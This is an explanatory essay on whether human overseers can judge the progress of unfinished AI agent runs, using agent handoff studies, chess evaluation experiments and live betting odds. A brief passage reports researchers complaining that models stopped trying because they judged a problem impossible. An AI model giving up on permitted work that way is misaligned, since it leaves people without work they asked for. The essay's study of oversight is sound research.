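# Can human overseers judge the progress of an unfinished AI agent task?

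## What it means to judge an unfinished task

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. Some agents now work on one task for hours or days. For most of that time nobody can tell whether the task will succeed, but people still have to judge the work to decide whether to let the agent continue, what to correct, and which steps to reward.

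A run from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty of judging an unfinished task. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. One researcher worked on the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview for a week, and Anthropic says the model did most of the work on its own. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage fees. Someone rating that run at hour thirty would have had to decide whether it was going well with perhaps half the money spent and no finished attack to examine.

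People on Anthropic's cryptography project made judgements of this sort during the work. Willison (2026) reposted some of their prompts. In one, a researcher complains that the models don't try because they think the problem is impossible. In another, a researcher refuses to change targets. Both prompts rest on a guess that more effort in the same direction would produce results, which nobody could check at the time.

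A trajectory, or run, is the full record of an agent's actions and observations on one attempt at a task. A partial trajectory is the record up to some step, before the outcome is known.

Waiting until a task ends to judge it costs money and lets early mistakes compound. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, explains that a wrong hypothesis changes which files the agent opens and which edits look plausible to it. A slip in the first few steps can therefore grow into a long, coherent, failed run, which someone who notices in time can stop or redirect. Judging only the outcome also hurts reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts. If only final success is rewarded, an agent that reproduced the bug and found the responsible module but didn't finish gets the same zero as one that browsed unrelated files. *OSWorld-Pro*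 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, makes the same criticism of tests that inspect only the final file. Its tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, each depending on the one before, and such a test cannot distinguish an agent that failed at the first subgoal from one that failed at the ninth. For the benchmark, people labeled every step instead, which took 5 to 20 hours per task.

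### The same program in different hands

What a judge at hour thirty would most like to know is the success probability of the state: the chance that the task ends in success from here, given who or what carries it on. Yao and colleagues define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

V(h, π) = P(success | h, π)

where h is the partial trajectory, including the task description, and π (the "policy") is whatever chooses the remaining actions. In principle anyone could measure it by brute force: copy the workspace a hundred times, let π finish every copy, and count the successes. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same idea to single actions. The value of an action is the chance of success after taking it, and the value of a state is the average over the actions that the policy would choose there.

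An unfinished task's chance of success depends heavily on π, the agent that continues it. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through tasks and had a different model finish. In one case, the strong model GPT-5.6 Sol was 45% of the way through a task on IPython, an interactive shell for the Python language. It had written the implementation and tests, but quoted file paths with spaces in them still broke the code. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller and much cheaper model, took over, did not fix the bug, and failed. When Sol continued from the same point, it reproduced the bug, fixed it and passed.

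One continuation each is only an anecdote, but the averages are just as lopsided. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, Li and colleagues cut runs off at 30% of their length, with these success rates:

| Who did the first 30% | Sol finishes | Qwen finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.8–73.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 54.9–56.6% |

When the same model starts and finishes the task, the figure is its success rate when working alone. The ranges cover two ways of passing on the history, directly in the successor's context or as a log file the successor can search.

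Take the programs that Qwen left behind. In Qwen's hands they were worth 29%, and in Sol's over 70%. A person who looked at them and said "probably doomed" would be right in one case and wrong in the other, with identical files on the screen. (Sol did slightly better from Qwen's start than from its own, but the difference is three to six tasks out of 113, too few to build on.)

Inherited work can still affect the result when a stronger model takes over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60.7% of the tasks alone and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2%. When Opus took over Haiku's runs with the full history, it solved 69.2%, which closed less than half of the gap between them. Deleting the history and keeping only Haiku's edited files raised this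 to 72.4%. With a GPT pair, the same deletion raised the rate from 67.5% to 79.7%, compared with 83.7% for the stronger model alone. Li and colleagues also found that the model Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of DeepSWE alone but only 47.8% when it continued Qwen's runs with the history in context.

So the state of a task includes the transcript that the successor reads as well as the files, and bad groundwork can leave a strong agent worse off than starting from scratch. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which covered 6,120 takeovers of interrupted coding tasks, likewise found that the ease of resuming depends on the successor as well as on what the predecessor hands over. The successor may also be partly human. At hour thirty, the HAWK run's chance of success depended on having a researcher at the keyboard, so a rater who imagined the model working alone would have been estimating the chance of success under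 different conditions.

### Three questions in similar words

People who collect ratings of agent runs may ask how good the current state is, whether a step helped, or whether the task will succeed. These questions sound alike but have different answers. The answer to the first is V, and the answer to the second is the change in V from before the step to after it. The third has a yes-or-no answer, which depends on how that one run ends.

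An agent with a 90% chance of success might delete a useful test, lowering its chance to 80%. The step was bad, but the state is still good and the task will probably succeed. Another agent with a 5% chance might finally find the right module, raising its chance to 15%. That step helped, but the run will still most likely fail.

Before a task ends, a sensible answer to "will it succeed?" is V for the agent at work, which is why people confuse the two. Once a judge has seen the ending, the answer is the known outcome, which can differ from V. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with AI judges on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A judge model read 462 complete runs and scored every action from 0 to 1. When asked whether the task would succeed, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing,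 because every action in a run shares the same ending. When asked whether the action had helped, it scored them 0.36 higher. These results come from an AI model judging runs of at most 30 actions, and people may show a different gap. But anyone who has seen the ending and answers the first question literally would have the same reason to score a run's actions alike.

A progress label is a person's judgment of whether a step, or the state it led to, brings the task closer to success. Annotators need a more concrete criterion than a change in V. Wang and colleagues had theirs mark which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. They define progress as an observable, meaningful advance. Checking one's work usually doesn't count unless it reveals something that changes the next action. Some steps remain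 ambiguous even with these rules. Wang and colleagues concede that if a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably mark it either way. The definition of V suggests why, since whether such a step helps may well depend on whether the agent will find the bug.

### Foresight and hindsight

A person judges a step in foresight when they have seen nothing that happened after it, and in hindsight when they can see later steps or the outcome. The two judgements can differ sharply even when the same person answers the same question about the same step.

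In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, opened the microwave, heated the mug and put it back. When the judge model was not shown any later steps, it scored placing the cold mug at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. When it was shown the whole run, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. Without the later steps, the judge gave the higher score to the action that resembled the finished task, even though opening the microwave was the one that led to completing it.

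Human ratings can also come before or after the outcome is known. *RLHS* (2025) compares users who rate an advice-giving chatbot on the spot with users who rate it after seeing how their decision turned out, at least in simulation. Users who rate on the spot are partly rating a prediction of how the decision will turn out, so training on their ratings gives the chatbot an incentive to make that prediction too optimistic.

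Judgments made in hindsight are legitimate for training, since the run is over by then. But they are weak evidence of what an overseer could have known partway through, and datasets don't always separate hindsight from what was knowable at the time. The annotators for OSWorld-Pro reviewed whole runs. If the agent restarted or changed its method, they counted a subgoal as complete only at its first full completion in the final attempt. An overseer couldn't apply that rule during the run, because they wouldn't yet know which attempt would be the final one.

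### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a person states a chance of success for each of five half-finished runs, and three of them succeed.

| Run | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.8 | success | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.4 | success | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.3 | failure | 0.09 | 0.36 |
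| Mean | 0.6 | | 0.172 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better, and this forecaster's is 0.172.

Discrimination is the ability to rank cases that succeed above cases that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score (here, one minus the stated chance of success) than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs. The forecaster orders every pair correctly except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

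Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Five forecasts are far too few to test this. In *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) explain that a 70% forecast partway through a task means that about 70% of the situations the forecaster can't distinguish from the current one end in success. Two calibrated people can therefore give the same run different probabilities if one has read more of it.

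Suppose a forecaster answers 0.6 every time because 60% of such tasks succeed. That figure is the base rate, meaning how often tasks of this kind succeed before anything is known about the present attempt. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which run to stop. Their AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts half. Their Brier score is 0.24, somewhat worse than 0.172, but the same method would score about 0.05 on tasks that succeed 95% of the time. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the base rate alone would have scored. AUROC can also mislead, because a rater who only knows which tasks are easy can do well on a set that mixes easy and hard tasks without reading any of the runs.

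A forecaster can also rank runs well but give bad probabilities. Halving all five forecasts leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but raises the Brier score to 0.283, worse than the lazy forecaster's. Yao and colleagues point out that picking the best of several attempts at the same task requires only the right order. However, deciding whether to spend another $50,000 on a single run requires the probability itself.

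Single embarrassing misses deserve some leniency. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner show that in a two-team contest without an overwhelming favourite, the eventual loser will at some point have had a 90% chance in about 11% of games, even when every forecast is perfectly calibrated. The argument carries over to any task with two outcomes. A calibrated forecast that starts at p reaches a higher level x with probability at most p/x, since on average it must not drift. At most a share 1 − x of the runs that get there go on to fail. Dividing by the share of all runs that fail, 1 − p, gives

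P(forecast reaches x | failure) ≤ p(1 − x) / (x(1 − p))

with equality if the forecast moves smoothly, without jumps. For tasks that succeed 70% of the time, up to 26% of the failed runs will have deserved a 90% rating at some stage. One confident rating of a run that later collapsed proves nothing against the rater.

### Agreement is not correctness

Many datasets of step labels have no outcome-based check, only a measure of how often independent annotators agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with those a reviewer gave before seeing them, and report a kappa of 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. Annotators marked progress on about 60% of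 steps. If reviewers did so equally often, the two would agree on 52% of steps by chance, and a kappa of 0.869 would mean they agreed on roughly 94%.

That consistency is impressive, but the annotator and reviewer worked from the same detailed rulebook, which settles many cases in advance. For instance, a step toward an infeasible subgoal can never count as progress. If the rulebook counts steps that look productive but lead nowhere as progress, two careful people will agree on the wrong label. High agreement therefore shows only that they apply the same standard. Low agreement would reveal errors, because when two people give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong.

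To check whether the labels are right, someone would have to run a specified agent from each labelled state many times and record the outcomes. Yao and colleagues consider this impractical for long tasks, which is understandable when a run costs $100,000. Evaluators usually rely instead on the one outcome that occurred. Because that outcome is a single draw from the probability being estimated, it becomes useful only when combined with outcomes from many other runs.

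Any case in which people judged unfinished work therefore needs answers to these questions:

- What did the judge see: a snapshot, the history so far, or later steps as well?
- What did the judge predict: the value of a state, the effect of a step, or the final outcome? And who was going to carry the task on?
- What served as the truth? It may have been a recorded outcome, a set of repeated continuations, or just another person's label.
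- What would the simplest baseline have scored, such as stating the base rate every time?

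## Chess masters rating a position in five seconds

A chess position is an unfinished task that many people have practised judging. Players evaluate positions throughout every game, and their evaluations can be compared with those of engines, the chess programs that have long outplayed all humans. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) measured how well strong players evaluate positions at a glance.

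Sixty-three tournament players saw 56 positions for five seconds each. After the board vanished, they chose one of seven verdicts, from a decisive advantage for Black, through equality, to a decisive advantage for White. More than half of the answers came within 2.5 seconds. The positions came from recent games between players rated about 2600, so that participants were unlikely to have seen a published analysis, and no king was in check or about to be mated. The engine Fritz 12 supplied the correct verdicts. With the verdicts numbered from −3 to 3, a player's error is the difference between their number and the engine's, so calling a decisive advantage "equal" is an error of 3 points.

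On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The weakest participants were candidate masters, rated from 2000 to 2199, who would beat almost any casual player. The strongest group included eight people rated above 2700, when only 39 people in the world had ratings that high.

Average errors fell from 1.58 among the candidate masters to 1.17 among the elite. Whether those are good scores depends on what someone who ignored the board would have got, and the design makes that easy to work out, because each of the seven verdicts was correct for exactly eight positions. A person who always answers "equal" has a mean error of

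(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 = 12/7 ≈ 1.71

while random answers average 16/7, or about 2.29.

| Group | Players | Mean rating | Mean error | Improvement on always "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 | 32% |

All four groups did far better than random. But the candidate masters barely did better than a rule that needs no chess knowledge, and the error of some of the best players alive was only about a third lower than the rule's.

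Chassy and colleagues emphasise a different number: rating explained 44% of the variance in error between players. That is a strong relationship for a psychology experiment, and it shows that the test measures something real about chess skill. It doesn't show that the judgements were accurate, since a test can rank judges well while all of them make large errors. Their regression line is

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × rating

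so 100 rating points buy a reduction of about 0.07. The line reaches 1.71 at a rating of about 1990, just below the weakest participants. If it holds a little further down, good club players with five seconds to look would do no better than always answering "equal".

The comparison is slightly unfair to the players. Someone who usually sees which side is better but exaggerates the advantage can have a mean error near 1.71, yet their ratings still contain useful information, which using the scale more cautiously would reveal. But a rater who knew only which side was better, and called every position a "clear advantage" for that side, would have a mean error of 6/7, or 0.86, even after guessing a side in the equal positions. The world-class players did worse, so they probably missed a fair number of advantages or gave them to the wrong side.

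The players were less accurate on crowded boards. Their mean error was 1.31 in positions with about 16 pieces and 1.50 in positions with about 25. Both sets contained the same mix of verdicts, so the baseline error is 1.71 for each. The players' error was about a quarter lower than the baseline on the simple positions and about an eighth lower on the complex ones.

Errors also grew as positions became more lopsided. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts see few extreme positions, because players resign, and so never learn them well. The scale alone would produce much the same pattern. An answer can miss by at most 3 when the position is equal but by as much as 6 when it is decisive, and random answers would miss by an average of 1.71 and 3 respectively. Caution has a similar effect, because an unsure player who stays near the middle of the scale makes the largest errors at the ends.

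### What the time limit hides

Players normally take far longer than five seconds to orient themselves in a new position. Chassy and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which this took 3.1 and 2.3 minutes on average. They chose the short limit to isolate intuition from calculation, so the errors above are errors of first impression and don't show how well a grandmaster could judge a position in ten minutes.

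More time does improve grandmasters' decisions. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters who played the same opponents in a slow tournament, at about three minutes a move, and in a blitz tournament, at about 7.5 seconds a move. A chess engine estimated that the average move lost 0.20 pawns in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones. They conclude that even elite players depend on deliberation, and they reject the view, which they attribute to Chassy and colleagues among others, that expertise is mainly intuition. Choosing a move is a different task from rating a position, so the 0.18-pawn difference can't be converted into steps on the seven-point scale. Still, it would be surprising if more time helped players choose moves but didn't help them rate positions.

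Two older experiments gave players more than five seconds. Holding (1979) allowed three minutes per position, and Charness (1981) allowed ten seconds for endgames, where few pieces remain. According to Chassy and colleagues, the better players gave the better evaluations in both, so skill also helps when players have longer to look. But the strongest participants in either study were Class A players, rated below 2000, who were weaker than everyone in the 2023 experiment. Since both time and strength differed, comparing the older studies with the 2023 experiment cannot show how much the extra time helps. That matters for supervising an agent, because supervisors have minutes or hours. They are also often not experts in the task, so Holding's players resemble them more closely than Chassy's do.

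### Whose play the engine predicts

All of this treats the engine's evaluation as the truth, but that evaluation is itself a forecast, which assumes that a very strong player will play both sides from here on. Stockfish's developers now define +1.00, which once meant an advantage worth one pawn, to mean that White would win 50% of games if Stockfish played on against itself. An evaluation of 0.00 means an almost certain draw.

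People get different results from the same number. The chess site Lichess converts an engine's advantage into a player's expected share of the points with the curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

where x is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn and k is 0.00368, a value based on games between players rated 2300 on the site. An advantage of +1.00 then gives 59%. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, fitted the same kind of curve to recent classical games between evenly matched grandmasters and needed a k of 0.00755, which makes +1.00 worth 68%. (That curve is too generous from about +3.00 upward, because grandmasters sometimes spoil won games too.)

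A higher-rated player can make up for a position that a chess engine rates as worse. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 10,317 tournament games and found that a rating lead of 150 points offset a deficit of more than a pawn on Stockfish's scale, or 0.6 to 0.7 pawns on the scales of three other engines. They also found that, at the same engine value, people scored 2–3% less when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's. The player to move has the first chance to blunder, and the effect vanished in games between computers, which seldom blunder.

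Even players with equal ratings can get different results from equally good positions. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) compared a version of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500 with humans rated 1500 to 1520. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, on a scale fitted to the engine's own games, the engine averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The fit is evidently rough, since the engine should have averaged close to 0.75. That doesn't affect the comparison between the engine and the humans, who scored lower at every advantage Keren tabulated. Keren attributes their lower scores to calculation errors and time pressure.

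The most careful test of the engine's standard uses positions that the engine rates as level. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of zero and that Lichess users reach often. For every game that passed through one of these positions, Park predicted White's score from the players' ratings and the time limit, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. A position's skew is the average of these differences. If the positions were also level for people, the skews would be random noise, and measuring them again with other players would give unrelated numbers.

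Park therefore split the accounts into two groups and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same group. The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean pure noise and 1 a perfect carry-over, and sampling error can explain most of the shortfall from 1. Skews from October 2025 predicted those from June 2026 with a slope of 0.90. So some positions that an engine rates as even consistently favour one side when humans play them. In the most skewed positions, the side that tends to lose also took longer over its next move, about 4.2 seconds on an adjusted scale, compared with 2.5 for the other side.

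The cause is still unknown. A position may be harder for one side to play, or the players who steer into it may have studied it at home. Either would produce the skew and the difference in thinking time, and Park says only an experiment that randomly assigns players to positions could separate the two explanations. About three-quarters of the data come from blitz, so the skews may shrink in slow games.

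Using a standard that describes engines instead of people probably explains little of the masters' error in level positions. Park's typical skew is about two percentage points of score, and only 71 of the 1,661 positions showed a skew of five points or more in the same direction in both groups. On Lichess's curve, five points correspond to an engine advantage of about half a pawn, perhaps one step on the seven-point scale. An average error above one step needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that the masters had only five seconds to look at an unfamiliar board.

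The standard causes more trouble in how it weighs errors. Two Lichess bloggers, experience and spirit, studied 76,540 games between closely matched titled players for *Is the First Engine Advantage a Good Predictor of the Outcome*. White won about 25% of games when its first opening edge was 0.1 to 0.2 pawns, and about 28% when the edge was 0.4 to 0.5 pawns. A master who calls the second kind of position "equal" may lose a point on the scale for a mistake that hardly matters in play between humans. In unbalanced positions like Keren's, an engine's verdict can greatly overstate how certain a human's result is. The seven verdicts don't specify who will play on, so a master who assumed human players could be right and still lose points.

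### Errors against perfect play

An engine's verdict is also only an estimate. For positions with six pieces or fewer, the exact result is known, because computers have worked backward from every possible ending and stored the result of perfect play by both sides in a database called a tablebase. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) uses a tablebase to find blunders, defined as moves that worsen the player's result under perfect play, for instance by turning a win into a draw. Using a tablebase avoids marking a player down for choosing the second-best of two winning moves, which can happen when an engine is the judge.

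They examined 24.6 million decisions from an amateur chess server, concentrating on games with three minutes per player, and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. Their main measure of a position's difficulty is almost crude. The blunder potential, β, is the share of legal moves that are blunders, or the chance that a player moving at random would go wrong. Actual blunder rates roughly follow

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

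which is the rate for a player who is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for the elite. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%.

Difficulty mattered more than skill over the range found in actual play. Amateurs' error rate rose more when the blunder potential increased by 0.2 than when their rating fell by 600 points. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. To compare the factors directly, Anderson and colleagues trained a model to tell blunders from sound moves, using equal numbers of each. The model was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given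 only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy.

Skill still matters. Among players in exactly the same position, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Small differences per move also add up over a game. With ten seconds left, blunder rates ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on skill. If those rates applied to forty independent decisions, the better player would avoid blundering in all of them 13% of the time, and the weaker player 4%. A judge predicting whether the next step will go wrong should look mainly at the situation, but the skill of whoever is doing the task matters more when predicting how the whole task will end. In a few common positions, though, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

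Anderson and colleagues' findings on time look odd beside those of Vidulich and Tsang. Blunder rates hardly changed with the time remaining as long as a player had more than about ten seconds left on the clock. Moves that took over three seconds were blunders more than 8% of the time, compared with 4% for moves played almost instantly. Anderson and colleagues don't think that reflection does harm. Players seem to slow down when they notice they are in difficulty, much as Park's players hesitated on the side that tended to lose, and the extra seconds don't fully make up for the difficulty. All of these games were fast, so no player spent three minutes thinking about a move.

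Anderson and colleagues also ran the experiment in this literature that comes closest to testing whether people can forecast someone else's success. They put pairs of endgame positions online, with both players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which of the two White had gone on to blunder. About 720 visitors from chess forums gave some 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.69, well above guessing. Although the visitors could see the whole board and understood it, they did worse than the model, which scored 79% on the same task. Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from blunder potential, which is based on a count of the possible blunders. This gave the model an unfair advantage, since counting them takes a tablebase that the visitors didn't have.

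A verdict based on perfect play leaves out how many of the available moves win. If only one move in thirty wins, the tablebase still records a win, but a tired human may have little chance of finding that move. That chance usually matters more to an agent's overseer than the result of perfect play.

### What chess players have that agent overseers lack

Chess is a game of perfect information. Someone who sees the board and knows whose turn it is can see everything that determines the result of perfect play, apart from the earlier moves that matter for a few rules about castling, *en passant* captures and repeated positions. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) point out in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* that many real settings lack complete measurements of the situation, the costs or the outcomes. An agent's workspace may contain thousands of files, and its success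 may depend on a remote service or a hidden test that nobody has looked at.

Even in chess, a judge can't learn everything about the players from the board. Anderson and colleagues compared blunder rates in identical positions reached through different last moves by the opponent. In more than 10% of the common positions they checked, the rates differed by at least five percentage points. The previous move may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or it may reflect how well that player understands the current game. Something similar happened to the coding agents that did worse when they inherited a predecessor's transcript along with its files.

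Chess also has an enormous supply of finished games. Every position in Park's collection occurred more than a thousand times in half a month, so the results come close to a direct measurement of the probability of success. A skew of two percentage points is detectable only because there are so many games. A long agent task, by contrast, usually yields only one outcome.

Lastly, chess players learn quickly whether they were right. A blitz game ends within minutes, and an engine can then check every judgement. Players also study books on how to evaluate positions. The masters in the five-second test had years of such feedback and study, and they scored between 8% and 32% better than always answering "equal". People who supervise agents have more time to look but far fewer finished cases to learn from, and if they stop a doubtful run, they never find out whether it would have succeeded.

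## Live odds during football and basketball games

People can bet on a football match while the teams are playing, and the odds at any moment imply the crowd's estimate of each team's chance of winning. Unlike a chess engine's evaluation, live odds forecast the result these particular players will produce. Researchers can check those forecasts against thousands of final scores.

Most of the research uses Betfair, the largest betting exchange, where customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) gives the odds on a match between Germany and Italy. A £1 bet returned £1.93 if Germany won, £3.90 for a draw and £4.30 if Italy won, including the stake. A bettor on Germany breaks even in the long run if Germany wins one time in 1.93, so the odds imply a 51.8% chance of a German win. The other odds imply 25.6% for a draw and 23.3% for an Italian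 win. The three add up to 100.7% because bettors who accept an existing offer get slightly worse odds than those who post their own and wait. Dividing each by 1.007 makes them add up to 100%, giving 51.4%, 25.5% and 23.1%.

Bettors who stake more money move the price further, and people who think the price is about right have no reason to bet. Whelan explains that the price equals the average belief under some assumptions about how much people stake, but can differ from it under others. Automated programs also place a large share of the bets on Betfair. So accurate odds don't show that one spectator could judge a match equally well.

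The odds are accurate. *How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2020) compared about 1.9 million prices for a home win with the results of 7,703 matches in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. At every price level, teams won almost exactly as often as the price implied. Prices were slightly too high for unlikely winners and slightly too low for likely ones; teams priced at 81%, for example, won about 82% of the time. The largest error in the fitted curve was about one percentage point.

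### Why a correct estimate has no predictable drift

A forecaster who gives a team a 60% chance now but expects, on average, to give it 70% in ten minutes already has grounds for saying 70%. Let p(t) be the probability of success given everything known at time t. The average of p(t + 1), over everything that might happen in between, must equal p(t). Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Its next change may be large, but the forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average.

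That doesn't mean the price should stay still after a goal. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, give an example in which one team would score 1.0 goals in an average match and its opponent 0.7. The stronger team leads 1–0 after 30 minutes, with 65 still to play including stoppages. If goals arrive at random at these rates, its chance of winning is 77.7%. It would be 95.3% at 2–0 and 35.4% at 1–1. These are the possibilities for the next minute:

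| Event | Probability | Change in the leader's chance | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader scores | 1.05% | +17.6 points | +0.18 |
| Opponent scores | 0.74% | −42.4 points | −0.31 |
| Nobody scores | 98.2% | +0.13 points | +0.13 |
| Total | | | 0.00 |

When a football team leads by one goal, its chance of winning rises slightly in nearly every minute, but occasionally an equaliser cuts it by more than half. Someone who looks only at the minutes without a goal could mistake the correct rise for a slow reaction by the betting market to the goal that put the team ahead.

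### Prices after a goal

Unlike most news, a goal reaches everyone watching at about the same time, and few people seem to see it coming. According to *Do Betting Markets Sense a Goal* (2025), neither the bookmaker's odds nor the stakes on the scoring team changed significantly just before the first goal of a match.

*Information and Efficiency* (Reade and Croxson, 2013) avoids the problem of the slow climb by using goals scored just before half-time. Nothing happens on the pitch during the break, so a correct price has little reason to move. If traders were still absorbing the goal, the price would keep moving in a predictable direction. The paper found that prices updated quickly and fully. The sample was small, at 53 matches according to Gauriot and Page or 160 according to Whelan. The test also can't detect a price that settles immediately at the wrong level, such as one that jumps to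 70% when the true chance is 75% and stays there through the break.

Finding that kind of error requires final results. Choi and Hui compared the odds two minutes after the first goal with who won in 2,017 matches. They measured how surprising the goal was by taking the opponent's chance of winning one minute before the goal and subtracting the scoring team's chance at that time.

When the likelier winner scored, prices implied 1,014 wins in 1,299 matches, and the scoring teams won 1,067. The prices were about four percentage points too low, so traders had under-reacted. In 145 other matches, the scoring team had been at least 40 points less likely to win than its opponent. Prices implied 42 wins and the scoring teams won 38, a difference that luck could easily explain. Choi and Hui still conclude that traders over-react to very surprising goals, based on models fitted to all the matches.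 Under-reaction turns into over-reaction when the scoring team's deficit in win probability is about 41 points in one model and 56 in the other. The evidence for under-reaction to expected goals is much firmer. In their more detailed model, the average error when trading resumed was 2.1 points for under-reactions and 1.4 for over-reactions, and it shrank by about 40% a minute.

Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, report something close to the opposite. In 882 Premier League matches with at least one goal, they found prices too low for outsiders who scored first, especially late in the match, and too high for favourites who scored early. Betting on the underpriced teams 20 seconds after the goal would have returned 35% on home teams and 70% on away teams. Five minutes after the goal, the returns were 12%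 and 25%. These figures are probably inflated, since the same matches determined which bets to place, and the two largest returns come from only 78 and 64 bets. (They say a test on 100 matches held back from the fitting gave similar results.)

Part of the conflict comes from the definition of surprise. Late in a goalless match, a draw is likely, so both teams have a similarly low chance of winning. An underdog's goal in the 80th minute is therefore only mildly surprising by Choi and Hui's measure, and both studies find that traders under-react to such goals.

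The two studies do contradict each other on strong favourites. Among scoring teams that had been at least 60 percentage points more likely to win than their opponents, Choi and Hui counted 183 wins in 191 matches, where prices implied 173. Angelini and colleagues identified 34 matches in which the home team's price was too high after it scored, mostly early goals by favourites. The home team won 22 of them, where the odds implied about 29. Both samples include Premier League matches from 2009 to 2011, so different eras can't explain the gap. Choi and Hui's count deserves more trust because it is larger and because the 34 matches were selected using their own results. Angelini and colleagues also found that prices before kick-off overrate favourites, but Whelan found no such bias in more than 200,000 matches and suspects that their sample was too small or unrepresentative.

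Gauriot and Page made the most careful comparison, using shots that hit the post, where it is close to chance whether the ball goes in or bounces out. Of these shots, 970 went in and 4,206 stayed out. They compared each shot with shots from almost the same spot, on average 54 centimetres away, that had the opposite result. If traders misjudge goals, prices should be further off after the goals than after the near-misses. The difference was 1.1 points towards under-reaction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.1, so it may be zero.

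Their comparison removes any error already in the price before the shot, because the same error remains after a near-miss. The same data appeared to show significant under-reaction in several situations before they made this comparison, which removed most of it. This helps explain why the studies' conclusions differ. Gauriot and Page measured how well traders respond to the goal itself, while the two studies of first goals measured the whole error in the price afterwards. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent would care about the whole error.

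One large pricing error remained after a correction for testing 132 combinations of score, time and bet. When a goal in the last 15 minutes broke a tie, the scoring team's price was too low by about 17 points. Most of the error faded quickly, but some was still there five minutes later. The estimate is based on 296 shots, which would include fewer than 60 goals if the usual one in five went in.

Traders' limited funds may be as much the cause as their beliefs. A late winning goal takes the price from near 0 to near 1, and traders have to buy at higher and higher prices to move it that far. By then, many may have little money left to bet. Trading after these goals averaged about £86,000, compared with £17,000 after goals in general.

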